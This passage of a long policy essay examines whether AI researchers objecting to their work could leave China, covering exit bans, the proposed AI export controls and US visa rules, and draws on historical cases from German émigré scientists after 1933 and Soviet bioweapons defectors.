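Officials need not tell a person about a ban if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". This exception is wide enough that they could easily apply it to an AI researcher banned for endangering technological security. Border officers tell her only what the deciding department's notice to them allows. Hamamoto thinks that on one reading a person might first learn of a ban at the airport, but he declines to go further until there are real cases.

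The right to challenge a ban is also useless while the ban is secret, because nobody can appeal against a decision she has not heard of. A scientist who plans to leave for good has no safe way to find out whether she is banned. If she asks the authorities, she draws attention to herself, and if she goes to the airport and is stopped, she may reveal her plan. Soviet refuseniks were at least told that they had been refused, even if the refusal gave no more reason than Sakharov's did.

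### How an export rule can become an exit ban

China keeps a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. The ministries issue the catalogue under the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology import and export, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Article 4 of Order 841 covers breaches of those regulations, and Song and Guan list the catalogue among the rules the article refers to. Exporting a listed technology without permission therefore meets the article's first condition.

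On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Of these 23, the draft would prohibit the export of six and restrict seventeen, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's commentary. The restricted items include the core technology of frontier models, meaning the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the source code, the architecture and the methods for training the model and running it efficiently. A model counts as frontier if it meets any one of three tests:

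- Its developers used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, a measure of its size.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations.

ChinaTalk's analysts estimated that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. They counted four Chinese models above two trillion parameters. The ranking test is the vaguest. The draft does not specify whose ranking counts, and a high place on any of several measures is enough, including usage, so a company's technology could become restricted because its product is popular.

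The prohibited items include AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, certain high-performance agents for use in defence or core government systems, and models trained on what China calls "core data", the data whose leak would most seriously threaten the state. These are some of the projects most likely to trouble a researcher's conscience, but she could not get a licence to show an outside expert how such a system works, however good her reasons. The ministry's spokesperson made a serious argument for the ban, saying that non-state groups could use such tools to attack infrastructure and defence systems and that controls would help keep AI under human control. Many people who would support a researcher's refusal to work on these systems would also not want her to publish the code.

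*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, Xinhua, 2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that, under the draft, companies could still offer restricted models to foreigners through websites, apps and cloud services. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says would let developers export as soon as they file. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that there is no procedure yet for automatic licences in technology exports, and that officials could later use one to delay or block releases.

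No report that the proposed additions had been adopted had appeared by 3 December. The ministries took comments until 15 November. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, still described the additions as proposed, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned companies not to treat them as law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also calls them a proposal, though it seems to have been written while the consultation was open. CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026) cites a Reuters source who thought approval might come before the end of the year.

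One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October, and requires exporters to register exports of any of the 40 technologies beforehand. They must register when they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad or let a foreign party take control of it, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk thinks the change-of-control requirement in effect writes the Manus case into the rules. It is unsettled whether a failure to register would count as a breach under Article 4, but the article covers "other regulations" as well as the ones it names, so the ministry could argue it would. Some AI work was already on the list, because China added algorithms in 2020, when the American government was threatening to ban TikTok (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)).

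Suppose the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, and a researcher in Beijing is working on an unpublished model with 2.5 trillion parameters. She comes to think the model is dangerous and emails its architecture to a friend at a foreign university. Unless an exemption applies, she has probably exported a restricted technology without a licence. If the Commerce Ministry decides this may endanger technological security, it can stop her from leaving China for an unstated period, without having to show that the email did any harm.

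If she instead resigns and buys a plane ticket without sending anyone anything, she has breached no export rule and Article 4 does not apply to her. The article is therefore a much greater threat to disclosure than to refusal. It also gives her a practical reason to leave before speaking, because speaking first could prevent her from leaving. She might still be subject to Article 12, a declassification period or the approval list.

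Her position is less clear if she gets out, joins a foreign laboratory and explains her old employer's training methods. The Commerce Ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether conversations could count as a transfer, and to review in particular cases where employees join overseas competitors. Hamamoto, citing a law firm, adds that investment rules in force since 1 July 2026 forbid companies to move prohibited technology abroad by sending staff or giving technical guidance. An exit ban can affect someone abroad only if she goes back, so it would make visits home unsafe. If her relatives also need approval to travel, she might not see them for years.

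Telling outsiders that a programme exists, or that it is unsafe, could reveal a state secret even if it transfers no technology. Revealing a state secret is a much more serious offence than an unlicensed export.

### What legal basis does the approval list have?

Explaining Article 4 of Order 841, the lawyers Song and Guan write that nobody may be barred from leaving "solely by reason of his or her occupation or employer". Bloomberg's sources described people who needed permission to travel because their work mattered to the country. Both accounts can be right, because Bloomberg treats the approval requirement and the order as separate measures. If they are, the list rests on something other than the order, which neither Bloomberg nor the lawyers identify.

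The table compares the possible bases with what Bloomberg described. The last two columns are inferences from the rules, because no official has publicly explained the list.

| Possible basis | Whom it covers | Could it support approval for listed researchers? | Could it support approval for their relatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 841, Article 4 | Citizens who have committed certain breaches | No. Bloomberg mentions no breach, and the list existed months before the order took effect | No |
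| Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 12 | Anyone whose departure central departments decide may endanger national security or interests | Partly. It provides for bans, and officials could use the threat of one to make people ask first | Only if officials decide that the relative's own trip is a danger |
| State Secrets Law | People whose posts give access to state secrets, and those who have recently left such posts | Yes, for people in such posts | No, unless the relative also has such access |
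| Employers' internal rules | Employees | They could explain why some DeepSeek staff did not hold their passports, but employers cannot close the border | No |

Article 12 is the most likely legal basis for stopping researchers who have no access to state secrets from leaving. It lets central departments decide that a particular departure is dangerous, and they could do so solely because of an engineer's occupation. Song and Guan's reassurance is therefore correct about Order 841 but limited, because officials can still stop a researcher with a clean record under the older law, which doesn't require a breach.

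Requiring spouses and children to get approval to travel is much harder to justify from the published rules. Song and Guan, discussing public officials, say that Order 841 does not automatically extend restrictions to relatives who apply for foreign residence or nationality. Since a child on holiday has no model weights to disclose, officials would probably have to argue that the child's absence makes the parent more likely to leave. The rule would then restrict the child in order to keep the parent in China. If China had ratified the Covenant, it would have great difficulty defending such a rule.

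The list may also have no formal basis. Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of the Taiwanese government body that handles relations with China, told reporters that Order 841 would "legalize" border practices that had previously lacked legal grounds. His government has an interest in saying so, and he was speaking about the order rather than the list. But his remark fits an arrangement in which officials tell people to ask permission, and people comply because refusing would be unwise. Lawyers at CMS, a firm that advises foreign investors, make a milder version of the point in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), writing that the order and the investment rules now give an "express legal basis" for restricting travel in technology-export cases.

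Song and Guan explain that border officers can enforce a travel restriction only when an authorised body has formally imposed it and notified them. They add that public employers require staff to get approval before travelling, but that failing to ask is normally an internal disciplinary matter. If nobody has made a formal decision about a listed researcher, she might be able to pass through passport control without approval, though officials could make that decision on the morning of her flight without telling her. Bloomberg did not report whether anyone has tried to leave without approval.

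### What has happened since September

In September the Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, said that the new rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities and not citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to the Associated Press. This is probably true for nearly everyone. Reuters notes that Chinese people are generally free to travel abroad, and Song and Guan say that the order does not create a new system of exit approval. But the assurance does not help the people Bloomberg described, who have to ask permission to travel even if they have done nothing illegal.

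Nobody appears to have reported a use of Article 4's technology ground so far. Hamamoto, whose company sells export-control software, found neither detailed implementing rules nor a reported ban by 6 November, seven weeks after the order took effect. He cites a Kyodo News report from the day before the order took effect, which described companies as wary and said it was unclear how the order would work in practice. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that officials are holding back, because Article 6 lets them impose bans without explanation and people who hope to have a ban lifted have good reason not to talk to journalists.

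Bloomberg's two reports and the coverage of Manus also mention no AI researcher who left China, or tried to, because she objected to her work. They attribute the controls to fear of losing technology and talent, and don't suggest that officials are worried about moral objections. Some researchers may still have left or tried to leave because of such objections. One who left quietly would have good reason to say she wanted a better salary, particularly if her parents were still in China, and officials could refuse her a trip without knowing why she wanted it.

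Bloomberg suggested that the controls may push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. Officials list people once their work becomes important, so a researcher who might later object to her work can leave most easily while she is still junior, when she may know too little about the programme to have decided that it is wrong.

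## Does a scientist's departure slow the programme or strengthen its rival?

When a scientist leaves a programme, someone else usually takes over part of her work, so the programme loses the difference between what she would have contributed and what her replacement contributes. If she then works for a rival programme, the rival gains the difference between her contribution and that of the person who would otherwise have had her job.

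If a scientist contributes *H* a year at home and her replacement contributes *R*, the home programme loses *H* − *R* a year when she leaves. If she contributes *A* a year to the rival and displaces someone who would have contributed *D*, the rival gains *A* − *D*. The combined progress of the two programmes changes by (*A* − *D*) − (*H* − *R*) a year, and the rival's position relative to the home programme improves by (*A* − *D*) + (*H* − *R*).

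A scientist who thinks nobody should build the weapon ought to care about the two programmes' combined progress. If she thinks only that her own government should not have it, she ought to care about the rival's relative position. Joining the rival always improves that position if she is better than both her replacement at home and the person she displaces abroad, but it can either speed up or slow down combined progress.

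The numbers in this example are invented. A scientist contributes 10 units of research a year at home. She would contribute 8 to the rival, because she would have to learn a new language and new equipment. She would also take a job from someone who would have contributed 3, so the rival would gain 5. The table shows how the result depends on her replacement.

| Replacement's contribution | Home programme loses | Rival gains | Change in combined progress | Improvement in rival's relative position |
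|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 5 | +4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | −4 | 14 |

If she joins the rival, she speeds up the technology she objected to when her government can find somebody nearly as good, and slows it down when it can't. Her move makes no net difference if her replacement contributes 5 units. If she had gone to teach in a school instead, the rival would have gained nothing, and combined progress would have fallen by 1, 5 or 9 units, depending on her replacement.

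A scientist who is hard to replace can still speed up a technology's development by leaving for a rival, because the rival may lack her skills too. Suppose she contributes 10 units of progress at home and her replacement would contribute only 1. If she contributes 12 abroad, where the equipment is better, and displaces nobody, the home programme loses 9 units, the rival gains 12, and combined progress rises by 3.

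When a scientist moves to a rival programme, she takes her working hours with her, but her old colleagues keep her notes and methods. Whatever she tells the rival therefore adds to its knowledge without reducing theirs.

### What Germany lost after 1933

The best measurements of what a country loses when its scientists leave come from Nazi Germany. On 7 April 1933, soon after taking power, the Nazi government ordered the removal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. More than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) reports that 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, or 17.4 per cent, had been dismissed by 1941.

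In *Bombs, brains, and science*, the economist Waldinger (2016) compared how losing scientists and losing buildings harmed German university departments. The Nazis dismissed scientists, and Allied bombing in the Second World War destroyed buildings, both for reasons that had little to do with how the departments' research was going. Some departments lost many staff and others none, and the bombing was also uneven, so he could compare the damage from each. Simply comparing strong departments with weak ones would not separate the two effects, because strong departments attract both good people and good buildings.

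When a German university department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely output normally varies) and stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. The universities did not manage to replace the scientists they lost. In related work that Moser and colleagues summarise, Waldinger traced the lasting decline to weaker hiring. He found no evidence that losing colleagues made the remaining scientists less productive, but doctoral students did worse in departments that lost staff.

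*R* stayed well below *H* for a long time. But if good candidates avoided a damaged department and took jobs at other German universities, those universities gained part of what it lost. Waldinger's comparison between departments therefore cannot measure Germany's total loss.

### What the United States gained

Of the dismissed chemists, 26 became professionally active in the United States and another 26 in Britain. Moser and her colleagues measured the émigrés' effect on American invention. They looked at about 1.37 million patents that American inventors obtained between 1920 and 1970, in 166 fields where chemists from German and Austrian universities also held patents. Émigrés to the United States had patented in 60 of these fields. The other 106 served as the comparison group, so that a general boom in fields where Germans were strong would not distort the result.

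Moser and colleagues reported in 2014 that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent after 1933 in the émigrés' fields relative to other fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom anyway, so the economists predicted where they would be active from the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933. Nobody could have chosen those fields with American prospects after 1933 in mind. The estimate rose to 71 per cent, which suggests that émigrés had, if anything, ended up in less promising fields. American antisemitism may explain why. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. The estimates fell most when the economists accounted for each field's trend before the émigrés arrived, so the true effect may be smaller than either figure.

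Only 13 of the émigrés held patents, 157 in all, so their own patents explain little of the increase. They helped mostly by drawing Americans into their fields, and most of these newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 fields before. The émigrés' American co-inventors kept patenting in those fields through the 1950s. A rival can therefore gain much more from a scientist than her own work, and *A* should include the people she attracts and teaches.

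Immigrant scientists can also crowd out scientists already there. Borjas and Doran, whose study Moser and her colleagues discuss, found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived in the United States. The two groups may have been competing for a fixed amount of journal space and other resources. This is compatible with what Moser and her colleagues found, because a growing chemical industry had room for more inventors. A new arrival adds most when the rival is short of people and can expand.

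Neither study of the German émigrés can show how a departure affects a weapons programme. Waldinger measured scientific output, but a government can keep a weapon on schedule by taking the best people from universities, even as the universities decline. Moser and her colleagues studied chemists partly because patents are a good measure of invention in chemistry. They note that émigré physicists, including those who built the bomb, produced knowledge that was often classified and rarely patented. Both studies also concern large groups of people who lost their jobs within a few years. A ministry that loses one specialist can concentrate on replacing her, but German universities could not do that for hundreds of people at once.

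### Those who chose to go

Nearly all the chemists in these studies left because the government had taken their jobs. Of those dismissed, 87 per cent were Jewish, and most of the others had a Jewish spouse. Their departures were not refusals, and the German state had decided to do without them. When a scientist leaves by choice, her government wants to keep her and will try harder to make up the loss.

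Few German scientists left by choice. The 1933 law at first exempted Jewish professors who had fought in the First World War. One of them, the Nobel laureate James Franck, nevertheless resigned from his chair at Göttingen that April and published his reasons. Dozens of his colleagues signed a statement condemning him, and hardly any non-Jewish professor followed his example.

Erwin Schrödinger, an Austrian physicist who was not Jewish, gave up one of the most prestigious chairs in Germany in 1933 because he disliked the Nazis, and moved to Oxford. He returned to Austria in 1936. After Germany annexed it in 1938, he published a letter regretting his earlier opposition, but the authorities dismissed him anyway and he fled, eventually to Dublin. Max Delbrück, a physicist from a well-known Protestant family in Berlin, left in 1937 on an American fellowship after Nazi officials judged him politically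 unfit to lecture at a university. He turned to biology in the United States and later won a Nobel Prize for his work on viruses that infect bacteria.

Schrödinger objected to the regime rather than to any programme, and Delbrück left partly because his career was blocked. Neither had worked on weapons in Germany, and neither joined the Allied bomb project. Their departures embarrassed the German government and cost it two outstanding scientists, but it's hard to see how they could have slowed German rearmament. American biology gained a great deal from Delbrück, but Allied weapons research gained almost nothing from either man.

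### From German universities to the American bomb

When physicists left Germany in 1933, nobody yet knew how to release nuclear energy on a large scale, so there was no bomb programme for them to leave. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had been working in Berlin, thought of the nuclear chain reaction that autumn in London. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, still in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced a much lighter element. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled that summer, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split. More than five years after the dismissals of 1933, German science was still strong enough to make the discovery on which the bomb depended.

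Szilard and other émigrés knew the physicists who had stayed in Germany, above all Werner Heisenberg, and assumed that those physicists would see the military use of fission. In the summer of 1939 Szilard, with the help of his fellow Hungarians Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein, also a refugee, to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first provided only $6,000 for experiments.

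A calculation by two other émigrés, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, probably mattered more. In early 1940 both were in Birmingham, where, as foreigners of enemy origin, they could not join the university's secret radar work. They estimated that about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. The figure was much too low, but it made a bomb look practical. They had no evidence that Germany was building one, but argued that if it did, no shelter would protect people and the best answer would be the threat of a similar bomb. A committee the British government set up to examine their idea concluded in 1941 that it would work, and its report helped persuade the Americans to start a full-scale programme.

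Many émigrés then joined the Manhattan Project. Moser and colleagues write that Szilard, Wigner, Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe "formed the core" of the project, which gives too little credit to the Americans who ran its laboratories and the tens of thousands of people who built and operated its plants. Von Neumann and Wigner had also begun working at Princeton in 1930, before the Nazis took power. But the émigrés were important early on, when few people took the idea of an atomic bomb seriously. Franck, who had resigned in protest at the Nazi government, directed chemists on the project in Chicago.

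The effect of departures on the home programme is harder to estimate. Germany had a uranium project, with Heisenberg as its best-known member, but in 1942 officials decided not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, and the project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Germany was short of resources and expected the war to end before a bomb could be ready. Better physicists might have changed the officials' minds, but they could not have supplied the factories. Emigration therefore probably sped up the American bomb more than it delayed a German one.

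The émigré physicists' work on the Allied side makes sense if they objected to a Nazi bomb, since in 1940 they had good reason to fear one. Anyone who wanted to prevent nuclear weapons altogether would have had to judge the result very differently. By late 1944 Allied intelligence knew that the German threat was much smaller than the émigrés had feared, and Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at that point. Germany surrendered before the first bomb was ready, and the United States used the weapon against Japan. American physicists would surely have realised eventually that a bomb was possible, but if that had taken a year longer, the war might have ended without one.

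Émigrés also advanced the Soviet programme. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazi government in 1933, contributed to the British and American weapons programmes, working with Peierls in Britain and then at Los Alamos. He gave the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it.

### Where Chinese-trained AI researchers work

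Whether a Chinese AI researcher's departure would matter depends on how many people with similar skills remain in China and how many already work for American competitors. The best data come from surveys of people who write important research papers. These surveys cover ordinary migration, and none asked researchers whether they objected to their work.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up an earlier survey by the Paulson Institute, which studies relations between the United States and China. The survey took a random sample of 175 papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and recorded where their 675 authors had studied and worked. Of these authors, 100 had first degrees from Chinese universities and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 were working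 for Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were at institutions elsewhere.

Sheehan and Zhuang note that the ten who went back tended to be influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Counting the people who left therefore understates what the United States lost. Counts of departures from China can mislead in the same way, since a single founder may matter more than dozens of engineers.

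A smaller share of top Chinese graduates now seems to leave. Of the authors in the 2019 survey with first degrees from China, 56 per cent were at American institutions and 37 per cent at Chinese ones. When the Paulson Institute repeated its survey with authors from NeurIPS 2022, Chinese graduates had risen from 29 per cent of the sample to nearly half. The share of all authors working in China had grown from 11 to 28 per cent, while the American share had fallen from 59 to 42 per cent. In 2022 Chinese graduates made up 38 per cent of the top researchers at American organisations, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Multiplying these shares suggests that only about a third of the Chinese graduates in the 2022 survey worked in the United States, compared with more than half in 2019. The estimate is rough, but the fall is large enough that some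 error would not erase it.

The company DeepSeek illustrates how much China can now do with people it has trained itself. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Hoover Institution, Stanford University, April 2025), Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of 201 of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five main papers. More than half of the 201 had never studied or worked outside China. Only 49 had held a research position in the United States, and most of these had stayed for a year or less.

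A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations were known, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. This is compatible with the finding that 87 of 100 researchers stayed in the United States, because the two studies started with different people. Sheehan and Zhuang began with researchers already working in America and checked who had left. Johnston and Zegart began with people who had helped to build a Chinese company's models, so naturally most of them live in China. The 70.3 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many Chinese researchers return.

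The most useful number for somebody considering leaving DeepSeek may be 31, the number of people who appear on all seven papers. That group did not grow as the total number of authors rose from 223 to 356. If those 31 know things about building the models that the others do not, the company would find it difficult to replace one of them. Most of the other 325 could probably leave one at a time without slowing it much, because China now has many people with similar training. Authorship is an imperfect guide, however, because an author list can include people who did very little and leave out the manager who decided what to build.

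Moving to an American company could make a researcher more productive. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that the United States has a major advantage in access to the most advanced chips, and a researcher with more computing power can test more ideas. This matches the invented case in which the scientist contributed 12 units abroad, and it makes a transfer between competitors more likely to speed up AI as a whole. But American companies also have many good applicants, which raises *D* and reduces their gain from any one arrival. Which effect is larger probably differs from person to person, and nobody has measured it.

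A researcher can also help the country she left without returning to it. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that China has other ways to benefit from its scientists abroad and may not gain on balance when they come home. If so, Chinese AI loses less than it appears to when a researcher moves to California.

### Getting into the United States

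A researcher who wants to leave China for the United States must get past Chinese travel controls and also obtain an American visa. The visa rules have changed several times since September 2025, when President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new applications for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. The payment mainly affected applicants outside the United States, so it fell on researchers still in China rather than on those already working in American laboratories.

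A federal judge upheld the $100,000 H-1B payment in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Another blocked it in June 2026, and a third did so on 30 September, twelve days after Trump had extended it for another year. The government appealed against the September ruling on 9 October. It is not collecting the money at present but has said it intends to if the court order is lifted, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*. It has separately proposed a fee of $103,265 for many H-1B petitions, but this has not taken effect.

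Most of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed would have entered by a different route, as graduate students. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published a rule that would have limited student stays to four years at a time, less than most American doctorates take. A judge struck it down on 16 November, according to the National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods*. The next day another judge suspended new restrictions on student internships, according to *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026) by the law firm Jackson Lewis.

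Staying permanently has become harder too. The Labor Department suspended eight companies, including Microsoft, from the programme that handles the usual first step towards an employment-based green card, according to the Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026). In November the department also proposed stricter rules for all employers, including a requirement to advertise the job to American workers for at least 90 days first, according to Masuda Funai's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026).

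The courts have so far stopped several of the harshest measures, and a well-paid AI researcher may find an employer willing to pay even $100,000. The uncertainty is still a serious problem for someone who has to leave quietly, because she may not know whether her visa will be granted or what it will cost until she has resigned and attracted attention at home. These American barriers help the Chinese government keep its researchers. They also mean that fewer of those who do leave work for China's main competitor, which hurts the researcher, though anyone worried about a race would welcome it.

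### When leaving makes a difference

A departure is most likely to weaken a programme when very few people can do the work and the scientist does not take it up elsewhere. The effect also grows if other people leave with her or refuse to take her place. Germany lost whole groups of specialists after 1933, and its universities suffered long afterwards. A lone departure from a large team with good successors has little effect on the programme, particularly if nobody outside learns of it. The scientist may still have good moral reasons to go, because leaving ends her contribution, but it is unlikely to delay the weapon.

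Leaving can speed up a race if the scientist resumes the same work for a competitor with more money or better equipment, or if she brings a competitor ideas it lacked. She cannot choose who replaces her at home, but once abroad she can usually decide whether to work on the next version of the same technology. A researcher who left a Chinese laboratory because she thought its models were dangerous could easily add to the danger by building larger ones in San Francisco. She would add less to the race by taking up medical research or testing models for dangerous behaviour, though even safety work can help a company release its products sooner.

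A scientist's account of her old programme can start or speed up a rival one, even if she never works for it. Warnings in 1939 and 1940 about a German atomic bomb were based on guesses about what German physicists might do. The warnings helped lead to the Allied bomb, although Germany was not close to building one. A scientist from inside a secret programme could correct such guesses, but if her account is alarming, the government she tells may decide to build the same weapon.

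## What happened when Soviet bioweapons scientists left and told what they knew?

In the 1980s British and American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was secretly developing germ weapons, but they knew few details and could not prove it. Two senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Kanatjan Alibekov (now Ken Alibek) in 1992, then left the programme and told them about it. Both had directed the work they described, whereas the émigrés who warned of a German atomic bomb had been guessing.

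### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and in force since March 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), they removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection from the original British draft. A government could therefore cheat with little risk as long as nobody inside the program talked.

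The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that General V. I. Ogarkov set up in 1973. It looked like a civilian biotechnology agency, and some of its staff made ordinary medicines, but it followed the Defence Ministry's orders on weapons.

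The treaty allowed research on dangerous germs for defensive purposes, but Biopreparat's research was not defensive. Its scientists tried to make plague bacteria that antibiotics could not kill, set off explosions in sealed chambers to learn how well germs would spread, and designed factories that could switch to making weapons in a war. Leitenberg estimates that the Soviet system as a whole could have made thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of being ordered to.

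Most employees did not know the purpose of their work. Officials gave every secret activity a cover story, called a "legend". According to Biopreparat scientists cited in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006), anyone who grew curious about an institute would hear that it did secret work on defence against germs. Staff could hardly refuse work whose purpose they did not know, so in practice only a few well-informed managers could.

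### Vladimir Pasechnik

Pasechnik had trained as a physicist and worked on the biological uses of polymers. In the mid-1970s officials offered him an institute to run in Leningrad, the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations, with an unlimited budget and 400 scientists to recruit. He said later that he had expected to do basic research. The institute began serious work in about 1980. It studied tularaemia, a debilitating disease that people can catch from rabbits, and from 1985 it worked intensively on plague. Because the institute was in the middle of a city, its staff used harmless vaccine strains, while another Biopreparat institute, at Obolensk outside Moscow, handled the deadly ones.

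Nobody told Pasechnik directly what the institute was for. He told the journalist Mark Urban that he worked it out from top-secret documents officials sent him, and that he learned the programme broke a treaty only after he defected. His ignorance of the ban is plausible, because the Soviet press had reported the treaty without printing the articles that contained it. In *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), he recalled colleagues who told themselves that the job was well paid and they had no reason to change it. He doubted that plague shells would be useful in battle, since soldiers would not fall ill until the fighting was over, but he thought plague bombs dropped on a city of 100,000 people would kill about half of them.

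The Irish Times obituary *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* reports that he also told interviewers he had repeatedly tried to move some of the research to civilian purposes and had become more and more distressed. These attempts failed, and he defected during a trip abroad in late October 1989.

Accounts of the trip differ. Urban describes a business trip to Britain, and The Irish Times a scientific conference. Zilinskas writes that Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum, and that British officials flew him to England a few hours later. Inquirer's *UK poisonings leave Soviet defector's family in fear*, a 2018 report that quotes his son, also places the defection in Paris. Hidden Wiltshire, a local-history website, adds that he had gone to France to sign a contract for laboratory equipment and had never been allowed abroad before. Paris is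 the most likely place. If the website is right about his earlier travel, he defected on his first trip abroad, so his years in the job after learning its purpose are weak evidence that he was content with it.

When Pasechnik left his family in the Soviet Union in 1989, he could not have known that the state would let them go. They joined him in stages through the 1990s, and none of these accounts describes threats against them like those Amiri's family may have faced.

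He told British intelligence that the separate institutes formed one network, which was working on genetically altered plague and hiding behind civilian research. Intelligence staff had been debating whether the Soviet programme was meant only for the battlefield or was "strategic", meaning that it could decide a whole war by attacking cities. Christopher Davis served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff and helped with the debriefing. In *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview for the American public television series Frontline, he said his heart sank when he read the first message because it pointed to a strategic programme.

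Davis also said that his colleagues had been sure by the mid-to-late 1980s that the Soviet Union had a large offensive programme, but that many academics had not believed them. He had an interest in saying so, but the microbiologist David Kelly, who took part in the later inspections, gives much the same account. In 1979 anthrax spores had escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, but Western governments made no concerted response. Kelly (2002) writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* that these governments had gathered a great deal of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but that only Pasechnik's defection made the evidence credible enough for senior politicians to act. Pasechnik therefore mainly changed how big they thought the programme was and how many people were willing to believe in it.

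### How Moscow decided to keep lying

Soviet officials knew at once whom they had lost and what he could reveal. Papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, show how they responded. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents a selection of the papers in translation.

Pasechnik's defection started an argument inside the Soviet government, and the side that wanted even a little openness lost. In December 1989 officials decided to keep blaming the Sverdlovsk deaths on natural causes. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent fifteen people a draft of a slightly more open policy, suggesting that the government tell the West it was investigating the accident and exchange some information with the Americans. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident at the military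 site, and that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the proposal, blaming "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members wrote that the deputy minister had had no right to disclose such things.

The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg dates it to mid-March, but Hoffman's May date is more reliable because he published the notes of the Soviet official who received the protest. On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a three-page summary of the programme. Hoffman calls the summary very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners.

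Gorbachev's part is disputed. Hoffman thinks it is unclear how much Gorbachev knew before Zaikov's letter. Leitenberg, relying on Politburo documents, is certain that Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal while he was denying it to President Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. In July 1990 officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write a reply for the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. On 1 August Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons." By Leitenberg's count, Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 without getting the Soviet government to close the programme.

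### What the inspectors saw

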